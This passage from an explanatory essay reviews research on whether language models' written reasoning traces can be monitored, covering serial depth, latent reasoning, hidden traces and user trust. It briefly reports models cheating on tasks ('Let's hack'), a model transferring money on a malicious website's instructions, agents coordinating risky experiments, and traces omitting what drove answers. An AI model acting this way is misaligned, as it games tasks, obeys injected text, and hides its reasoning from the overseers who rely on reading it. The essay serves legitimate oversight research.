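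This fits the iGSM experiments, in which swapped traces were of little use on long chains of dependent quantities.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the argument into a number. Counting layers would not work well, because a layer can be simple or complicated. They instead break the calculation into operations on at most two numbers, and count the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Operations that can happen side by side count once. Adding four numbers, for example, takes two rounds: two sums of two numbers, then the sum of those sums. Here is their count for a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

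```
                   multiply    add up    cut off at zero    total
first layer           1          -              1             2
second layer          1          2              1             4
output                1          2              -             3

9
```

**Opaque serial depth** is the length of the longest such chain between points that a person can read, such as the tokens of a trace. Strictly, it is the length for the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is usually infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper limits from the networks as built. For Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters, the limit is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds only 20. At the maximum length, the limit is 11,662.

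The figure of 11,662 is an upper limit on the length of a hidden chain, and a model may use much less of it. One useful step of reasoning may also take many additions and multiplications. The figure therefore does not show which tasks require a written trace, though picking the option that a professor recommends surely does not require one. Korbak and colleagues point out that tests of faithfulness usually fail to separate what a model needs to write from what it tends to write, so the hint experiments provide little evidence about tasks too long for a single run.

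A different architecture can greatly change the limit. A recurrent network passes an internal state from each token to the next, so its hidden chains can grow with the length of the text. Ignoring logarithms, the depth for 100 layers and 100,000 tokens is on the order of 100 for a transformer and 100,100 for a recurrent network. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find no limit if a model can also store unreadable notes and use them later.

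The result also depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma revises a block of text over as many as 48 steps instead of writing one token after another. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives the model a depth of 23,571 if people can read the intermediate drafts, which is only 1.1 times the depth of a comparable Gemma 4 model. If people can't read them, the depth is roughly multiplied by the number of steps, although the model usually needs only 12 to 16.

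Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose two ways to decide whether a model's written reasoning is readable. Researchers can test whether the text lets them answer questions about the model's reasoning, as the monitorability evaluations by Melody Guan and colleagues do. Or they can ask what training rewarded, since text that a model learned to produce by imitating people is more likely to be readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) develops a measure along the lines of the second approach. A developer can determine the score before training begins, from the architecture, the training recipe and the way the system will run. But the measure allows all normal kinds of later training, including reinforcement learning, so a low score does not guarantee that people will still be able to read the text after that training.

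### Traces that people cannot follow

The argument from serial depth shows that some information the model needs is in the text, but not that the words carry it in their ordinary sense. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could use tokens with completely different meanings, but they don't expect this, because models learn from human writing first and tend to keep using language as people do. Even if the words keep their ordinary meanings, a trace for a hard task might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning.

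Reinforcement learning may weaken a model's habit of reasoning in readable English. A reward that depends only on the answer does not favor readable reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models trained this way drifted away from readable English. Rewarding the written reasoning directly is also risky, because a model trained to keep it short or inoffensive may stop writing down things that influence its answers.

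R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese is the best-known example of such drift. It is a mild one, since a bilingual reader can follow a sentence that changes language. DeepSeek added curated English traces for R1, which made the text easier to read, but Kambhampati and colleagues say that they also made the answers less accurate and brought no measured improvement in the validity of the traces as derivations.

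A trace can also be hard to check even when it is written in plain English. Kambhampati and colleagues reproduce one that R1 wrote for a planning puzzle in which objects "crave" one another and the possible actions include Feast, Attack and Succumb. The trace contains the starting conditions, a restatement of the rules and several abandoned attempts, and it runs for pages before reaching a plan of four actions. Each sentence is readable, but checking the whole trace would take much longer than checking the plan. The high legibility scores in the study by Emmons and colleagues therefore do not mean that people can readily verify long traces.

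### Reasoning without words

Some experimental models reason without words. Two newer designs, Coconut and CODI, feed the final vector from each run of the model back in as the next input instead of turning it into a token, and return to ordinary tokens only for the answer. This removes the readable tokens between runs, so hidden chains of computation can become much longer.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, first tested whether latent reasoning models need their vectors. They trained small language models, with 124 million and about one billion parameters, to use six vectors per problem. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer when the researchers removed all six. Coconut's advocates had suggested that it searches many paths at once on these puzzles. But when Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained one model to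 answer either with vectors or directly, it was almost equally accurate both ways. Coconut's earlier advantage over models that answer directly probably came from the training data.

On school arithmetic the vectors did matter, and many of them were readable. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and the model has to work out how long she needs for 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The researchers converted each vector into a ranked list of tokens, as the model does before it writes. The top tokens for three of the vectors were, in order, 30, 40 and 70, which are the results of 10 × 3, 5 × 8 and 30 + 40.

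To test this on many problems, they looked for a complete correct solution among the ten highest-ranked tokens for each vector, and allowed numbers from the question as inputs. They found one for 65% to 93% of the correct answers, depending on the model, and for 24% to 36% of the wrong ones. Solutions to other problems appeared at most 8% of the time, so the length of the lists alone does not explain these rates. Without numbers from the question, the rate for correct answers fell to between 8% and 17% for three of the four models, because their vectors mostly held results rather than the numbers used to compute them.

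A second method does not require knowing the solution in advance. It starts with a calculation that would explain the number in a vector, changes one of the inputs in the prompt, and checks whether the vector changes to match. For example, if Carmen solves 4 crosswords instead of 3, the 30 should become 40. With three checks per step, this method found a complete chain of calculations for 93% of one model's correct answers when at least one check had to succeed, and for 67% when all three did.

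These checks show that the vectors carry information about the calculation but, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge, not that the model uses it. In the Carmen example, a stricter test would be to change the 30 inside the vector and check whether the answer moved from 70. Both designs also learn from worked solutions in ordinary notation, which is a reason to expect their vectors to be readable. A model that learned to reason in vectors without such examples might be much harder to decode.

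Researchers can use Gurnee and colleagues' lens to examine ordinary models in a similar way, but it too detects only what a single token can express.

### What developers show

Most people who use the leading models never see the text studied in these experiments. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares the features vendors documented in May 2026, reports that OpenAI provided summaries of its models' traces and a count of the hidden tokens. Google let developers view a model's thinking in one of its consoles. Anthropic's interface could return the full text, a summary written by a model, or nothing, and it returned nothing by default for the Mythos and Fable models. Kambhampati and colleagues, however, say that none of the three companies shows its actual intermediate tokens. Whichever account of Anthropic is right, a person reading a summary must also trust that it matches the trace, since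 it may leave out or tidy up some of the content.

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, want developers to measure how well people can monitor their models' reasoning traces and to publish the results with each model. They do not ask developers to publish the traces. Publishing the traces could lead companies to train them to look harmless, which might make them less informative.

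Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that as models do more within a single run, fewer tasks will require them to write anything down, and monitoring will have to rely more on their tendency to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without a written reasoning trace is consistent with this warning.

### Readers who cannot check the answer

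Some users read a trace in order to decide whether to believe the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether this works. They recruited high school graduates and gave them R1's answers to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. There were five groups of 25 people, and each saw a different kind of explanation:

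```
                                accepted         accepted        judged
shown with the answer          right answers    wrong answers    correctly
nothing                           60.4%            54.2%           53.8%
full trace                        75.0%            54.0%           60.4%
summary of the trace              66.0%            51.0%           56.2%
argument for the answer           74.0%            58.0%           58.3%
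arguments for and against         67.7%            46.9%           60.4%
```

In the table, people who saw the full trace accepted more of the right answers and almost exactly as many of the wrong ones, and they judged as accurately as those who saw arguments on both sides. Only the argument for the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers. Each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgments and each figure in the last column on about 200, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The table does not support Palod and colleagues' conclusions that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only arguments on both sides improve their judgment. The position paper by Kambhampati's group repeats the first claim.

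Another result supports their worry better. People rated the trace as helpful for 56.5% of answers. They accepted 86.7% of those answers but judged only 55.8% correctly. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted far fewer answers and judged 66.7% correctly. Finding a trace helpful was therefore not a good sign that the answer was right. People also rated the argument for the answer as more helpful for understanding how the model had reached it, although a different model had written that argument afterwards.

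### Whether a trace is a thought

In their position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati and colleagues mainly ask whether a person could follow the logic from the problem and the trace to the answer. They rely heavily on the maze experiments, in which they say the validity of the trace was only loosely linked to the correctness of the answer. They allow that some passages in a trace may correspond to reasoning, but they consider this correspondence accidental and expect it to fade as reinforcement learning plays a larger part in training.

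Kambhampati and colleagues criticize DeepSeek's remark that R1 had an "aha moment". A person who says "aha" reports a sudden change of mind, but they object that the model has no such inner state to change, and that each run of the model differs from the last only in that the text is one token longer. Their objection is a good reason not to read the word as a report of insight. But one more sentence can greatly change what follows, and in the study by Bogdan and colleagues, sentences that expressed doubt were among the most influential.

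They suggest, as a speculation, that a trace may work like an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some text A that makes a correct solution more likely:

```
P( correct | T + A )  >  P( correct | T )
```

On this view, training teaches the model to supply a suitable A itself. The formula doesn't require A to be true, valid or even made of words, so it covers garbled and swapped traces as well as correct ones. For the same reason, it doesn't explain why a wrong step in a supplied trace lowered accuracy in Wang and Reid's experiments, since an explanation would have to include what the step contained.

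Korbak and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of the same evidence. They agree that traces are incomplete, but compare them to the activations of a single layer, which are also incomplete and still worth studying. Models that cheated on a task have written "Let's hack" in their traces, and a model misled by a malicious website wrote that it was transferring money because the website had told it to. Puduppully and colleagues mention a more recent case, in which METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated a large group of agents. Based on the raw traces, METR reported that the agents had coordinated and drawn others into risky experiments, and that one had considered giving up its own success for the group's.

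The two positions are partly about different uses of traces, and someone could accept all of the following claims without contradiction. If a trace contains a plan to cheat, a reader has good reason to investigate, whether or not each step is valid. A trace without such a plan gives much weaker reassurance, since the hint experiments found many influences that the traces did not mention. Neither kind of trace establishes that the answer is correct. To establish that, Kambhampati and colleagues recommend checking the answer itself.

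Kambhampati and colleagues would have developers let models use whatever intermediate tokens or vectors make their answers most accurate. Korbak and colleagues would have developers treat the loss of readable traces as a disadvantage when deciding on training and architecture. Kambhampati and colleagues believe the readability is accidental and already fading, which would leave less to protect, but the studies of sentences in R1-style traces suggest that there is still something to protect.

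A third view, from philosophy, is that a model can reason by imitating the way people think out loud. Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue for it in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*. The model writes a step, tests it, finds errors and builds on its own text. A parrot, they say, does not gain information from its own utterances, so they want to retire the description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021. They accept that the models lack grounding and common sense, and that this makes their reasoning brittle. This imitation is at best part of what people do when they reason, but Kempt and Lavie think a different process can still reach a human level.

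They argue partly from training, which they say rewards logically sound steps that people prefer. Some methods do this, but the published recipe for R1 rewards the answer and the format, not the quality of the steps. Their stronger point concerns models that use a step they have written to correct or extend a solution, as in the base-16 example. It is hard to say what such a model lacks except understanding, and they deny that reasoning requires understanding. The same standard excludes the maze models with swapped traces, which solved problems after writing text about a different maze. Whether simulated reasoning is reasoning would then depend on the model and the task, and researchers would have to find out by changing the trace.

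Kempt and Lavie present their view as a break with the belief that reasoning requires a grasp of symbols. Their view departs less from that of Newell and Simon, who did not require that a symbol system understand anything. A model that writes an expression and then acts on it does something close to what Newell and Simon described in 1976.
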